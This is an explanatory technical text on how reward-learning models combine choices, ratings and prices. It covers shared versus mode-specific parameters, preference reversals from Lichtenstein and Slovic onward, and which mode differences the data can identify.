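# Shared values and mode-specific parameters in reward learning: hierarchical priors and cross-mode prediction

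## Choosing, rating and pricing as evidence about one reward

Reward learning infers, from what people say and do, a function that scores outcomes by how much people want them. Developers use it when nobody can write the scoring rule by hand, and then train a robot or a language model to score well on the learned function. People may choose between two options, rate one option on a scale, or name a price for it, and each of these ways of answering is called a response mode. Combining answers from several modes gives a developer more data, but experiments since 1971 have shown that people's answers shift with the mode. The developer therefore can't treat the modes as interchangeable and has to decide which parts of the reward they share.

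In the best-known demonstration, *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971), 173 undergraduates considered six similar pairs of bets. In one pair, the P-bet gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the $-bet gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average the two bets pay almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. The students first picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play each.

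The students chose the P-bet 51% of the time but priced it higher only 12% of the time. In 42.5% of cases, a student chose the P-bet but priced the $-bet higher; the opposite happened in 3.1%. Both are preference reversals, in which two modes rank the same two options in opposite orders. The gap between the two kinds of reversal narrowed when other students named the highest price they would pay to play (27% against 13%). It stayed wide among 14 carefully coached students who played for real money (32% against 5%). Many later experiments have replicated the pattern, as Li and Loomes (2022) note in *Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals*, though researchers still disagree about its causes.

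### From a value to an answer

A reward model treats the value of an option as latent, meaning that nobody observes it and the model has to infer it from answers. In the simplest version the value is a weighted sum of the option's features:

v(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each w is an attribute weight. For the two bets, the features might be the chance of winning, the amount to win and the amount to lose. A person with a large weight on the chance of winning will lean toward the P-bet. A link function turns the value, or a difference between two values, into an expected answer or a choice probability. Noise is the scatter in the answers that the value doesn't explain. The link function and the noise together determine the likelihood, the probability of the observed answer if the value were v.

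For a choice, the usual likelihood is the Bradley–Terry model, a logistic curve in the difference between the two values:

Pr(choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(v(A) − v(B))))

The number β sets how consistent the choices are. When β is zero the person chooses at random, and when it is very large the person nearly always takes the better option. Suppose someone values the P-bet at $3.50 and the $-bet at $3.30, and β is 2 per dollar. The logistic formula then gives a 60% chance of choosing the P-bet. Some researchers use the cumulative normal curve, written Φ, instead of the logistic one.

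A rating needs a way to cut a continuous value into a few marks. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, a method for learning one reward from several kinds of feedback, use the ordered logit model. It places cutpoints c₁, c₂ and so on along the value scale, and the person gives the mark k when the value, plus some noise, lands between two neighbouring cutpoints:

Pr(rating = k) = F(cₖ − v) − F(cₖ₋₁ − v)

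Here F is the logistic curve. With five marks and cutpoints at $1, $2, $3 and $4, the person above gives the top mark to the P-bet 38% of the time and to the $-bet 33%. The cutpoints need not be evenly spaced, so moving from four to five may require a larger increase in value than moving from two to three. A thumbs-up button has a single cutpoint. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) treats a thumbs-up as a comparison between the item and a threshold, so one formula, Φ(β(θᵢ − θⱼ)), covers both thumbs and pairwise choices.

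A price is the most direct of the three, provided that value is measured in money:

price = v + error

If the error is normal with standard deviation σ, the likelihood is the height of a bell curve centred on v. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, model prices this way and extend the idea to choices. In their model, a person choosing between a gamble and a sure amount y takes the money when y exceeds v plus a new error, drawn from a distribution specific to choices. A price and a choice are then both noisy evidence about v, but the price gives a dollar estimate, while the choice shows only whether v plus the error was above or below y. In the running example, with independent pricing errors of $1 for each bet, the P-bet gets the higher price 56% of the time.

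### Reward-rational choice

Choosing, rating and pricing are a small part of what people do that carries information about their wants. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a common form for many kinds of feedback. Each piece of feedback is a choice c from a set of options C, which the person may see or may only have in mind. A grounding function ψ maps every option to a behaviour of the robot, so that the reward r can score it. The person then picks options with a probability that rises exponentially with reward:

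Pr(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))), summing over all options c′ in C

With two options on a screen, this reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula. Switching a robot off takes more interpretation. The person chooses between "off" and doing nothing, and "off" stands for whatever the robot had done so far followed by standing still. Praise stands for what the robot did, and punishment stands for what the person had expected it to do. Jeon and colleagues do not work through a pricing case, though one could treat the possible prices as the option set.

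The robot learns by Bayes' rule. It starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible rewards before any answers come in. It then multiplies each reward's prior probability by the likelihood of the answers under that reward and rescales so that the total is one. The result is the posterior, the distribution after the answers. When a student picks the P-bet, the posterior shifts toward rewards that give heavy weight to the chance of winning. If answers are independent given the reward, their likelihoods multiply. Jeon and colleagues write the combined likelihood as a product in which each piece of feedback has its own βᵢ but the reward r has no index, which assumes that all the modes share one reward.

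### Three ways to divide the parameters

A noise-only model, which is a common default, makes the same decision explicit. In this model, all modes share the values and the attribute weights, and they differ only in how random the answers are. For example, *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* uses one set of utilities for ratings and comparisons but gives each its own signal quality.

Such a model has trouble with the two bets. For the person who values the P-bet at $3.50 and the $-bet at $3.30, more noise in pricing pulls the 56% chance of pricing the P-bet higher toward 50%, but no amount of symmetric noise pulls it below 50%. O'Donoghue and colleagues prove more generally that if noise is symmetric and one person's values are stable, the probabilities of favouring an option in choice and in price must lie on the same side of one half.

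Lichtenstein and Slovic tested an early noise-only model on their own data. They let p be the probability that a student truly prefers the P-bet, r the probability of misreporting that preference when choosing, and s the probability of misreporting it when pricing. The model then implies that the two kinds of reversal differ in frequency by (2p − 1)(s − r), which is zero if students are evenly split. Under the model, p(1 − p) can also be calculated from the observed shares. This product cannot exceed 0.25 for any probability p, but it came out at 0.295 in the first experiment and was also above 0.25 in the other two.

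That rejection is weaker than it looks because the model assumes that, within each mode, every student has the same error rate on every pair. Under looser assumptions about noise, the 51% and 12% could come from students who nearly all slightly prefer the $-bet, price carefully and choose almost at random. This is hard to believe, since 65% of the students never described a choice as a "slight" preference, but group totals cannot rule it out. O'Donoghue and colleagues re-examined 323 earlier experiments and found that the safer bet did better in choice than in valuation in 72% of them. They could statistically rule out stable preferences in only 20%, assuming that noise and preferences are both symmetric and independent of each other.

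Linked answers from the same people provide much stronger evidence. Using such answers and assuming normal distributions throughout, O'Donoghue and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that average values are equal for choosing and pricing in roughly 80% of 84 sets of experiments. Which average was higher varied from set to set. Some of the rejections may come from the normality assumption, since the valuations were visibly skewed.

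Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, had 60 people choose between bets, price them in cash, and state the probability of winning that would make a bet worth a given sum. They fitted each person with one attitude to risk and one level of randomness across all the tasks. For cash prices, the fitted model predicted the usual reversal in 21% of cases and the opposite one in 20%, but the observed figures were 45% and 3%. When people answered in probabilities, the model predicted 23% and the data showed 17%. A model with shared values and noise therefore fit the probability answers much better than the cash prices, which suggests that there is something particular about pricing in cash.

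At the other extreme, a model with separate parameters gives each mode its own values, weights and link function. It can fit the responses to the two bets, with weights that favour the P-bet in choosing and the $-bet in pricing. But ratings and choices then contribute nothing to the estimates for prices, so each mode needs enough data of its own. Without it, the model overfits, which means that it matches accidents of the sample along with the real pattern and so predicts new answers worse than a simpler model would. If ten people price the two bets and two of them happen to be in a reckless mood, the weights in a separate pricing model will reflect a taste for long shots that came from that mood.

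Partial pooling lies between these two. Each mode's parameter is the shared value plus a mode deviation, and the prior holds the deviations near zero:

wₘ = w + dₘ, with dₘ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ

Here m labels the mode, and τ is the between-mode spread. Setting τ to zero for every value, weight and link parameter, while leaving the noise levels free, gives the noise-only model. A very large τ gives the separate model. In between, a mode's estimate moves away from the shared value only as far as that mode's data justify. A later section derives the formula. The normal model of O'Donoghue and colleagues has a related structure. It gives each person one underlying value for choosing and another for pricing, and allows the two to be correlated. They could estimate only a lower bound on that correlation, and for the middle half of their sets the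 bound lay between 0.31 and 0.42. Choosing and pricing evidently have a good deal in common, even in data that reject identical averages.

### What the decision does to a learned reward

If a model can't represent a habit specific to one mode, it will fit that habit as part of the person's values. For example, if a developer fits a noise-only model to the bets and most of the data are selling prices, the fitted reward will put a heavy weight on the amount to win. An agent trained on that reward will pick long shots for people who take the P-bet half the time when choosing between the bets. Comparisons can also distort the fitted reward. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a study of language models as judges of text, found that judging answers in pairs amplifies small and often unimportant differences such as tone or style. A reward fitted to those judgements would count style as something people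 want. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the human may infer a worse reward than a designer could write by hand.

A model that gives each mode too much freedom fails to use what the modes have in common. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) scores AI systems from pairwise preferences and numerical marks together. Both kinds of data depend on one latent ability per system, while each judge has a separate severity. Because the ability is shared, the marks can make the ranking more stable where comparisons are sparse, and a system that appears in only one kind of data can still be ranked with the rest. Separate models would lose both benefits. Baur and colleagues also point out that when methods train one reward model per feedback type, someone still has to reconcile the scales and uncertainties of the different rewards afterwards. In the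 example of the two bets, one reward would rank the P-bet first and another would rank the $-bet first, but the agent can play only one bet.

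## Offsets, scales, link shapes and attribute weights

If the noise-only model is too rigid and separate models are too flexible, a developer has to decide what else may differ between modes. The candidates fall into a rough order, from a parameter that only changes how noisy the answers are to one that can reproduce any set of averages. Only some of them can put the P-bet ahead in one mode and the $-bet ahead in another, while the rest can't do so at any value.

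### Six kinds of freedom

Take a mode in which people answer with a number, such as rating or pricing, and write v(x) for the shared value of option x. If only the noise belongs to the mode, then

answer = v(x) + ε, where ε has standard deviation σₘ

Answers in a noisier mode scatter more widely around the same averages. An offset aₘ moves every answer by the same amount:

answer = aₘ + v(x) + ε

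This is the generous rater, who gives everything one mark more than other people would. A scale bₘ stretches or squeezes the answers:

answer = aₘ + bₘ·v(x) + ε, with bₘ above zero

Someone who uses only threes and fours on a five-point scale has a small bₘ. A mode-specific link replaces the straight line with any curve gₘ that rises throughout:

answer = gₘ(v(x)) + ε

The curve may flatten near the top, so that good and excellent options get almost the same mark while poor and mediocre ones stay far apart. (A later section looks at how far a straight line will do for ratings and comparisons.)

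The remaining two kinds change the value itself. With mode-specific attribute weights,

answer = Σ (wₖ + dₘₖ)·xₖ + ε, summing over the features k

where dₘₖ is the mode deviation for feature k. Options that are strong on one feature then do better in one mode than in another. An item-specific bias gives each option its own correction in each mode:

answer = v(x) + uₘ(x) + ε

For 50 bets with three features each, an offset or a scale adds one parameter per mode, weight deviations add three, and item biases add 50. The biases can match every average in the data, but they can't be used to predict anything about a bet that nobody has priced unless some rule ties them to the features. Link shapes and attribute weights have no strict order in the list, because a flexible curve may need more parameters than the three weights, but the weights can change which option ranks highest.

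### What keeps the order and what reverses it

Suppose v(A) is greater than v(B). A stays ahead if we add the same offset to both values, multiply both by the same positive scale, or pass both through the same rising link curve. In a choice between A and B, an offset common to both cancels. A shared offset or a rising link therefore can't produce a systematic reversal by itself. A flat stretch of the curve can bring the two answers so close together that noise often swaps them, but if the noise is symmetric, A still gets the higher answer at least half the time.

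Average prices need more care, because a curve can change their order without changing the order of typical answers. Suppose a person's median prices are $3.50 for the P-bet and $3.30 for the $-bet, and the errors multiply the price instead of adding to it. If the logarithm of the price has a standard deviation of 0.2 for the P-bet and 0.6 for the $-bet, the average prices are $3.57 and $3.95, but the P-bet still gets the higher price 54% of the time.

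Such unequal noise is realistic. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, had 184 people value the same bets four times each. The standard deviation of each person's values averaged £0.88 for an 80% chance of £12 and £4.32 for a 25% chance of £50.

Different attribute weights can reverse the order with no noise at all. Leave aside the small losses in Lichtenstein and Slovic's two bets, and suppose that in choosing, a person counts each percentage point of winning chance as 3 cents and each dollar of prize as 10 cents:

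P-bet: 99 × $0.03 + 4 × $0.10 = $3.37

$-bet: 33 × $0.03 + 16 × $0.10 = $2.59

In pricing, the same person counts each dollar of prize as 20 cents and leaves the other weight alone:

P-bet: 99 × $0.03 + 4 × $0.20 = $3.77

$-bet: 33 × $0.03 + 16 × $0.20 = $4.19

The order reverses when the prize weight exceeds 16.5 cents, the point at which the P-bet's 66 extra percentage points and the $-bet's 12 extra dollars are each worth $1.98. Doubling both weights would double both values and leave their order unchanged, so the reversal comes from a change in the ratio of the weights.

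In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) developed a theory of this kind of change, in which a feature's weight depends on how people respond. In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) explained the reversals between bets by scale compatibility, the idea that a feature gets more weight when it matches the units of the answer, so payoffs count for more in pricing than in choice. They attributed most reversals to people overpricing bets with a low probability and a high payoff.

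Weights may also shift for reasons other than compatible units. In *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, people compared alternatives with two attributes, such as price and quality. They favoured the alternative better on the more important attribute more often when choosing than when giving a monetary equivalent, and ratings fell in between. A reward model that covers all three modes may therefore need a separate set of weights for each, with the rating weights between the other two. *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk* links reversals to changes in which attributes people attend to. This is consistent with a change in weights, although attention is only an indirect measure of weight.

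### What noise alone can do

Let p be the probability that a person chooses the P-bet and q the probability that the same person's prices put it higher. If the errors in the two tasks are independent, the two kinds of reversal occur at these rates:

choose the P-bet, price the $-bet higher: p(1 − q)

choose the $-bet, price the P-bet higher: (1 − p)q

The pq terms cancel, so the difference is p − q. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, the rates are 36% and 6%. This person prefers the P-bet in both modes, only less consistently when pricing, yet the usual reversal occurs six times as often as the opposite one. A lopsided count of reversals is therefore weak evidence against shared values.

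Braga, in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, worked out the case in which people differ and those who lean toward the P-bet in choice also lean toward it in pricing. The covariance between the two leanings lowers both reversal rates by the same amount, so reversals are rarer than under independence, but the difference between the rates is still the average p minus the average q.

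Braga also found that a common way of reporting the data can mislead. Many researchers gave the share of P-bet choosers and the share of $-bet choosers who reversed. Suppose p and q are both 0.2, so that choice and pricing differ only because of noise. Each kind of reversal then happens 16% of the time. But 80% of P-bet choices come with a reversal and only 20% of $-bet choices do, which looks like a strong bias.

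Symmetric noise keeps p and q on the same side of one half, so it cannot by itself explain a person with p = 0.7 and q = 0.3.

Data do not always show which side of 50% a preference falls on. Kvam, Sokratous and colleagues (2021), in *Preference reversals between intertemporal choice and pricing*, asked 38 people about smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones. Participants favoured the larger, later payment 32% of the time in choice and 54% of the time in pricing. These figures are on opposite sides of 50%, but the 95% interval for pricing ran from 44% to 65%, so this test alone can't rule out that the apparent reversal is noise.

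### Skewed errors and mixed groups

The one-half test can fail when errors are asymmetric. O'Donoghue and colleagues show that when errors need only average zero, one stable value is compatible with any pair of probabilities. Suppose someone values a gamble at $3.50 and compares it with a sure $4. When pricing, the person errs upward by $1 with probability 0.7 and downward by $2.33 with probability 0.3, so the stated price falls below $4 only 30% of the time. When choosing, the person errs upward by $1 with probability 0.3 and downward by $0.43 with probability 0.7, and so takes the sure $4 in 70% of choices. The errors average zero in both modes and the underlying value stays at $3.50, but p = 0.7 and q = 0.3 for the safer option. The test holds in this setting when the two error distributions have the same median, and symmetry is one way to guarantee that.

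Real prices are skewed. In *Dynamic and distributional properties of prices* (Kvam and Busemeyer, 2018), 32 students priced gambles with payoffs of up to $20. Buying prices nearly always had a long tail of high values. Selling prices had the same tail when the chance of winning was low, but when it was high they clustered around the payoff, with a tail of low values. Selling prices for the P-bet and the $-bet should therefore be skewed in opposite directions.

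Whether such skews help explain reversals depends on how the true value is defined. If it is the mean, the typical P-bet price is above its true value and the typical $-bet price is below, which works against the usual reversal. If it is the median, the long tails tend to favour the $-bet.

Careless pricing can also produce a strong skew. Braga considers a person who sometimes names a price at random between zero and the prize, for bets that pay £8 and £32. The random price for the £32 bet is above £8 three quarters of the time, and in the remaining quarter either bet is equally likely to get the higher price. When pricing at random, someone who truly prefers the £8 bet will therefore misrank the pair 87.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for someone who prefers the £32 bet. Braga regards this as an upper bound, since few lapses are this extreme.

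A milder version relies on moods. Suppose a person values the P-bet at £2 and the $-bet at £1 on a gloomy day, and at £4 and £3 on a cheerful one. The person picks the P-bet in every direct choice. But if they price each bet in a separately drawn mood, they give the $-bet the higher price a quarter of the time.

Braga derived how far q, the probability of pricing the P-bet higher, can fall below p, the probability of choosing it, when every mood obeys expected utility theory, the standard economic model of choice under risk. In the worst case, the P-bet gets the higher price only when both moods favour it, which has probability p², and even then only half the time, so q can be as low as p²/2. Moods could in principle explain p = 0.7 with q = 0.3, although Braga finds the required mix of moods hard to justify. They can't explain a person who always chooses the P-bet but prices it higher less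 than half the time.

Averaging over different people also breaks the test. Let half of a group have p = 0.95 and q = 0.55, and the other half p = 0.45 and q = 0.05. Each person's p and q are on the same side of one half, but the group averages are 0.7 and 0.3. This takes a rather particular mixture, in which people who like the P-bet choose carefully and price sloppily, and people who like the $-bet do the reverse. The averages also can't differ by more than 0.5, because two probabilities on the same side of one half can't. O'Donoghue and colleagues found nearly all of the preference-reversal experiments inside the region that such mixtures allow.

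Loomes and Pogrebna's participants chose the P-bet 80% of the time, but only 14% of them gave it the higher median value when they valued the bets directly. This 66-point gap is larger than symmetric noise and mixing can produce together.

Their repeated questions also show that the gap arises when people value the bets directly. They estimated each person's cash value for a bet from repeated choices between the bet and sure sums. Those values contradicted the person's choices between the two bets in only 13 of the 184 cases, whereas the direct valuations gave 117 reversals of the usual kind and one of the opposite kind. Of the 117 people, 102 had chosen the P-bet all eight times, and 85 of those had a median value for the $-bet above £12, the most that the P-bet could pay. Neither moods nor ordinary noise explains this pattern well.

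### Biases that follow the item

A rising link can reverse the order of two bets only if it changes from bet to bet. Goldstein and Einhorn's 1987 expression theory relies on this kind of change. *Expression Theory and the measurement of apparently labile values*, a later statement of the theory, treats preferences as stable and attributes the inconsistency to how people express them on different response scales.

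For example, the satisfaction from a sum of money could be its square root. Loomes and Pogrebna's P-bet, an 80% chance of £12, would then lie 80% of the way from the satisfaction of £0 to that of £12, making it worth a sure £7.68. Their $-bet, a 25% chance of £50, would lie 25% of the way from the satisfaction of £0 to that of £50, making it worth £3.13. If the person sets each price at the same percentage of the prize, the prices are £9.60 and £12.50, so the $-bet gets the higher price although it is worth less. Each bet's price rises with its value, but the mapping from value to price differs between the bets. On the list of freedoms, this is an item-specific bias generated by a rule.

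Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) compared ratings with buying prices and found that neither contingent weighting nor expression theory fitted the data. They proposed that the rule for combining features changes between modes. For instance, a person might add chance and prize when rating but multiply them when pricing. A reward model can represent this by treating the product of chance and prize as an extra feature with a separate weight in each mode.

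Anchoring, which Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested in 1971, is a simpler rule. A person who has to price a bet starts from the prize and adjusts downward, but stops too soon:

price = s·prize + (1 − s)·v(x)

The fraction s is the part of the adjustment that the person never makes. With s set to 0.25, which fits Loomes and Pogrebna's averages, the predicted prices are within £1 of the observed prices for all five of their bets. For the last three bets, the values from choices come from different participants.

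| Bet | Average value inferred from choices | Price with s = 0.25 | Average stated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of £12 | £8.18 | £9.14 | £8.87 |
| 25% chance of £50 | £6.55 | £17.41 | £18.32 |
| 70% chance of £15 | £8.64 | £10.23 | £9.76 |
| 30% chance of £40 | £7.22 | £15.42 | £15.74 |
| 80% chance of £40 | £25.12 | £28.84 | £29.02 |

The anchoring equation is also a scale of 1 − s plus an extra weight of s on the prize, so scale compatibility could have produced the same numbers. We can't distinguish the two explanations using averages like these. The equation also fits individuals less well than it fits the averages. If everyone adjusted by the same fraction, people with high choice-based values should also state high prices, but Loomes and Pogrebna found a rank correlation between the two of only 0.17 for the £50 bet and 0.31 for the £12 bet. Stated values for the two $-bets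 correlated at 0.92. People seem to price consistently, but their prices are only loosely related to how they choose.

Kvam and Busemeyer modeled anchoring as a process that unfolds over time. A person begins with a starting price, which tends to be higher for a seller than for a buyer, and then imagines playing the gamble. Each imagined win moves the price toward the payoff, and each imagined loss moves it toward zero. The person answers when the support for some price reaches a threshold. Someone in a hurry sets a lower threshold, so the starting price has more influence on the answer.

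Simulations of this model reproduced the main skews in the students' prices. Time pressure raised selling prices, as expected if sellers start high. It also raised buying prices, which fits the model only if buyers also start above the price they would reach with more time. Kvam and Busemeyer had not yet fitted the model to individual people.

A related model, from *A Unified Theory of Discrete and Continuous Responding* (Kvam, Marley and Heathcote, 2022), separates what people perceive from how they report it. People judged the length of lines, either by picking a category or by marking a point on a continuous scale. The model compares each line with a very short and a very long reference line and accumulates evidence for each. Both response formats use the same evidence, and the balance between the two references determines the answer, but the formats differ in how much evidence a person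 needs before responding. The model also predicts that answers become more skewed near the ends of the scale. The study shows that a change of format can alter the speed, accuracy and spread of answers while the underlying evidence stays the same. It doesn't show that ratings and choices share a value, because people were making perceptual judgements, which have a correct answer.

Noise itself can depend on the items. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, propose that a comparison is hard when the options differ a lot feature by feature but little in total value:

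Pr(choose x over y) = G((v(x) − v(y)) / d(x, y)), where d(x, y) = Σ |wₖ(xₖ − yₖ)|

G is a rising curve that equals one half at zero. With the choice weights from the earlier example, the P-bet is worth $0.78 more than the $-bet. The bets differ by $1.98 on chance and $1.20 on prize, so d is $3.18 and the ratio is about 0.25. If a 73% chance of $4 replaces the $-bet, the difference in value stays the same, but the two bets now differ only in chance. The ratio is then 1, its maximum, and the choice is as easy as possible. For lotteries, Shubatt and Yang use a distance between the full payoff distributions, which works in a similar way. In their data on options with several attributes, people erred more than four times as often on the hardest comparisons as on the easiest.

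This noise biases people's answers when they value a bet against a list of sure amounts, though it favours neither option in a choice between two. People know how the amounts rank but not where the bet belongs among them, so their answers shift toward the middle of the list. A $-bet is hard to compare with cash, so its valuation can shift up substantially.

The theory therefore predicts that reversals depend on the units of the valuation. When Shubatt and Yang had people value the bets in chances of winning instead of dollars, the inconsistency with choice disappeared. *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals* is compatible with this theory, because its experiment made it easier to compare the bets with each other, while the proposed difficulty lies in comparing a bet with money. If Shubatt and Yang are right, a correction learned from dollar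 prices is specific to the dollar scale and the particular bets, so a developer can't apply it to every kind of pricing.

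## Which differences between modes the data can identify

Some of the parameters in the previous section may stay unknown no matter how many answers a developer collects. If each possible answer has the same probability under two settings of a model's parameters, more data from the same design will not help distinguish the settings. Statisticians call such parameters unidentified. To identify them, the developer needs a different design or an extra assumption.

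*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) groups together all the rewards that would produce the same data. If the group has several members, the data identify the reward only partially. This is sometimes harmless. For example, doubling the value of every available bet, or adding $10 to each, doesn't change which bet is best. An unknown ratio between two attribute weights is more serious, because it can change which bet is best.

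### What each mode leaves open

The probability of a choice depends only on the difference between the two options' values, relative to the noise. The person in the running example picks the P-bet 60% of the time, and would still do so if we added $10 to both values, or if we doubled both values and halved β. Choices therefore can't identify the zero point of the values or separate the size of the weights from the noise. Someone with strong preferences who chooses carelessly can look the same as someone who chooses carefully but has weak preferences. A feature that is always the same for both options also cancels out, so choices can't identify its weight. SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, the manual for a program that fits choice models, mentions an automatic warning for this case.

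Noise in people's choices also helps identify the reward. Error-free choices would show only the order of the options. With logistic noise, choosing A over B 60% of the time implies a gap of 0.4 on the logistic scale, and choosing B over C 73% of the time implies a gap of 1, so the second gap is 2.5 times as large, whatever the unit. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons can identify more of the reward than error-free ones if the noise has exactly the assumed form. They treat β as known, which fixes the unit. They also let people compare a sequence of actions with an empty one, whose reward is zero, and this fixes the zero point.

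Ratings with free cutpoints don't identify the zero or the unit of the value scale. In the earlier five-mark example, the P-bet's chance of getting the top mark stays at 38% if the values and the cutpoints all rise by $10. Multiplying the values, the cutpoints and the noise by three doesn't change it either. Most ordered logit models set the unit by fixing the size of the noise, but this doesn't set the zero. When one group of people gives more top marks than another, we can't tell from ratings alone whether its members like the options more or have lower cutpoints.

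A freely curved link adds another ambiguity. If good and excellent options get nearly the same average rating, the curve may flatten near the top, or the options may be nearly equal in value. The weighted sum limits this ambiguity, because if the values were changed to fit a different curve, they would usually no longer be a sum of separate contributions from each feature.

Factor analysts face a similar choice of unit when they infer a latent variable from several measures. They can fix one measure's loading (its weight on the latent variable) at one, fix the latent variable's variance at one, or make the loadings average one. In an example from *Explaining Constraint Interaction* (2018), all three methods give a ratio of 0.625 between two loadings and a correlation of 0.68 between two latent variables. The size of a single loading depends on the method, so only quantities like the ratio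 and the correlation can be interpreted regardless of which method was used.

A price comes in dollars, but it fixes the unit of value only if we assume that the price equals the value plus noise. With a free offset and scale, prices leave as much open as ratings do. Under some pricing habits they leave even the order of the values open. In the previous section, a person priced bets as if each percentage point of chance were worth 3 cents and each dollar of prize 20 cents. Those may be the person's real weights. But the person may instead value a percentage point at 3.33 cents and a dollar of prize at 11.1 cents, and then anchor on the prize, with s = 0.1:

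P-bet: value $3.74, price 0.1 × $4 + 0.9 × $3.74 = $3.77

$-bet: value $2.88, price 0.1 × $16 + 0.9 × $2.88 = $4.19

Both accounts imply the same price for every bet, but the $-bet is worth more to the person if they don't anchor, and the P-bet is worth more if they do.

Adding a second mode can help identify β. If prices show that the two bets are worth $3.50 and $3.30, and choices depend on the same values, then choosing the more valuable bet 60% of the time implies that β is 2. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that two data sources together narrow down the reward further than either alone when each rules out some rewards that the other can't. Their theorem assumes that both sources reflect one reward. If the values may differ between modes, the prices no longer determine the values behind the choices, and β is again unknown.

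### Comparing weights across modes

If a person's answers are twice as noisy when rating as when choosing, every raw weight from the ratings will be half as large as the corresponding weight from the choices, even if the person wants the same things. The developer therefore has to fix a common unit before comparing raw weights from two modes.

Helveston (2022), in *logitr*, a software package for choice models, describes two ways to set the unit. Preference space measures the weights relative to the noise. Willingness-to-pay space measures them relative to the weight on money:

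preference space: value = Σ wₖxₖ − α·cost

willingness-to-pay space: value = α·(Σ ωₖxₖ − cost), with ωₖ = wₖ/α

In both formulas, the noise has a fixed size and α is the weight on cost. Each ωₖ is the amount of money that one unit of feature k is worth. Now suppose that the bets carry an entry fee, and that a developer fits a separate model to each mode:

| Feature | Choosing, relative to noise | Rating, relative to noise | Choosing, relative to fee | Rating, relative to fee |
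|---|---|---|---|---|
| One percentage point of chance | 0.06 | 0.03 | $0.03 | $0.03 |
| One dollar of prize | 0.20 | 0.20 | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| One dollar of fee | −2.00 | −1.00 | −$1.00 | −$1.00 |

If the weights are measured relative to noise, the prize weight is the same across modes, but the chance and fee weights differ. If they are measured relative to the fee instead, the chance weight is the same and the prize weight differs. Both descriptions fit the answers equally well. Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, explains that the two forms are the same model, with identical likelihoods, when the weights don't vary at random between people. Any other attribute could also serve as the unit. The ratios between the weights also differ between modes, and this is the only finding here that doesn't depend on the unit. For instance, a percentage point of chance is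 worth 30 cents of prize in choosing and 15 cents in rating.

The same ambiguity affects the noise. Biswas, Bhat and Pinjari, in *The use of pooled RP-SP choice data to simultaneously identify alternative attributes*, combine travellers' actual trips with their answers to hypothetical questions. They note that a model can allow the noise to differ between the two sources only if at least one parameter is the same in both. In the table, rating is twice as noisy as choosing if the fee counts equally in both modes, but the two are equally noisy if the prize does. We can't tell from the answers which is true.

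Money is often a convenient unit. Weights in dollars don't depend on how noisy a mode is, so Helveston recommends them for comparisons between datasets. Helveston, Feit and Michalek (2018), in *Pooling stated and revealed preference data in the presence of RP endogeneity*, use them to combine survey answers with market purchases. Their pooled model has one set of dollar weights for the features that both sources cover and a separate α for each source, which makes it a noise-only model for those features. (A later section covers their simulation.)

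Money is a poor unit when the weight on money changes between modes, as scale compatibility predicts for pricing. If a developer divides every weight by the weight on money, the weight on money becomes one in every mode, and its increase in pricing appears as a drop in all the other weights.

The effect of a difference between modes also depends on where the model puts it. Hess illustrates this with income. If income multiplies the whole willingness-to-pay formula, it acts like a change in noise and leaves every dollar weight unchanged. If it multiplies only the cost inside the brackets, every dollar weight changes. To allow for greater sensitivity to money in one mode, a developer should therefore apply that mode's parameter to the cost alone.

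The choice of unit also matters once the model includes priors. *Discrete Choice Models in Preference Space and Willingness-to Pay Space* points out that a normal distribution has different implications for raw weights and for dollar weights. If the raw weights on a feature and on price are both normally distributed across people, their ratio, the dollar weight, has infinite variance. In Helveston's example with yogurt purchases, letting the price weight vary normally raised the variance of what people would pay for one brand by two orders of magnitude.

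Hess adds that independence is a substantive assumption. In a noisier mode, all the raw weights shrink together. Under a prior with independent deviations, this counts as several separate changes, but when the weights are expressed in dollars, only α changes. This favours priors on dollar weights, although models in that form are harder to fit. Helveston's software runs the search from several starting points to reduce the risk of ending at a poor solution.

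### What "shared" means

Even with the unit fixed, the data don't determine the shared value. In partial pooling, each mode's weight is wₘ = w + dₘ, so adding a constant to w and subtracting it from every dₘ leaves every wₘ and every prediction unchanged. Suppose the developer has enough data to be certain that the prize weights are 10 cents in choosing and 20 cents in pricing. The shared weight could be 10 cents with deviations of 0 and 10, or 20 cents with deviations of −10 and 0. The data identify the 10-cent difference between the modes, but not the shared weight or the individual deviations.

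The prior has to do the rest. A normal prior centred on zero favours small squared deviations, which total 100 when the shared weight is 10 or 20 cents but only 50 when it is 15. With two equally precise modes and no other information about w, the best estimate is therefore the midpoint. More answers won't make this estimate more certain. If the between-mode spread τ is 5 cents, w has a posterior standard deviation of 5/√2, or about 3.5 cents, even with unlimited data from both modes. (The next section deals with how to choose a prior for τ.)

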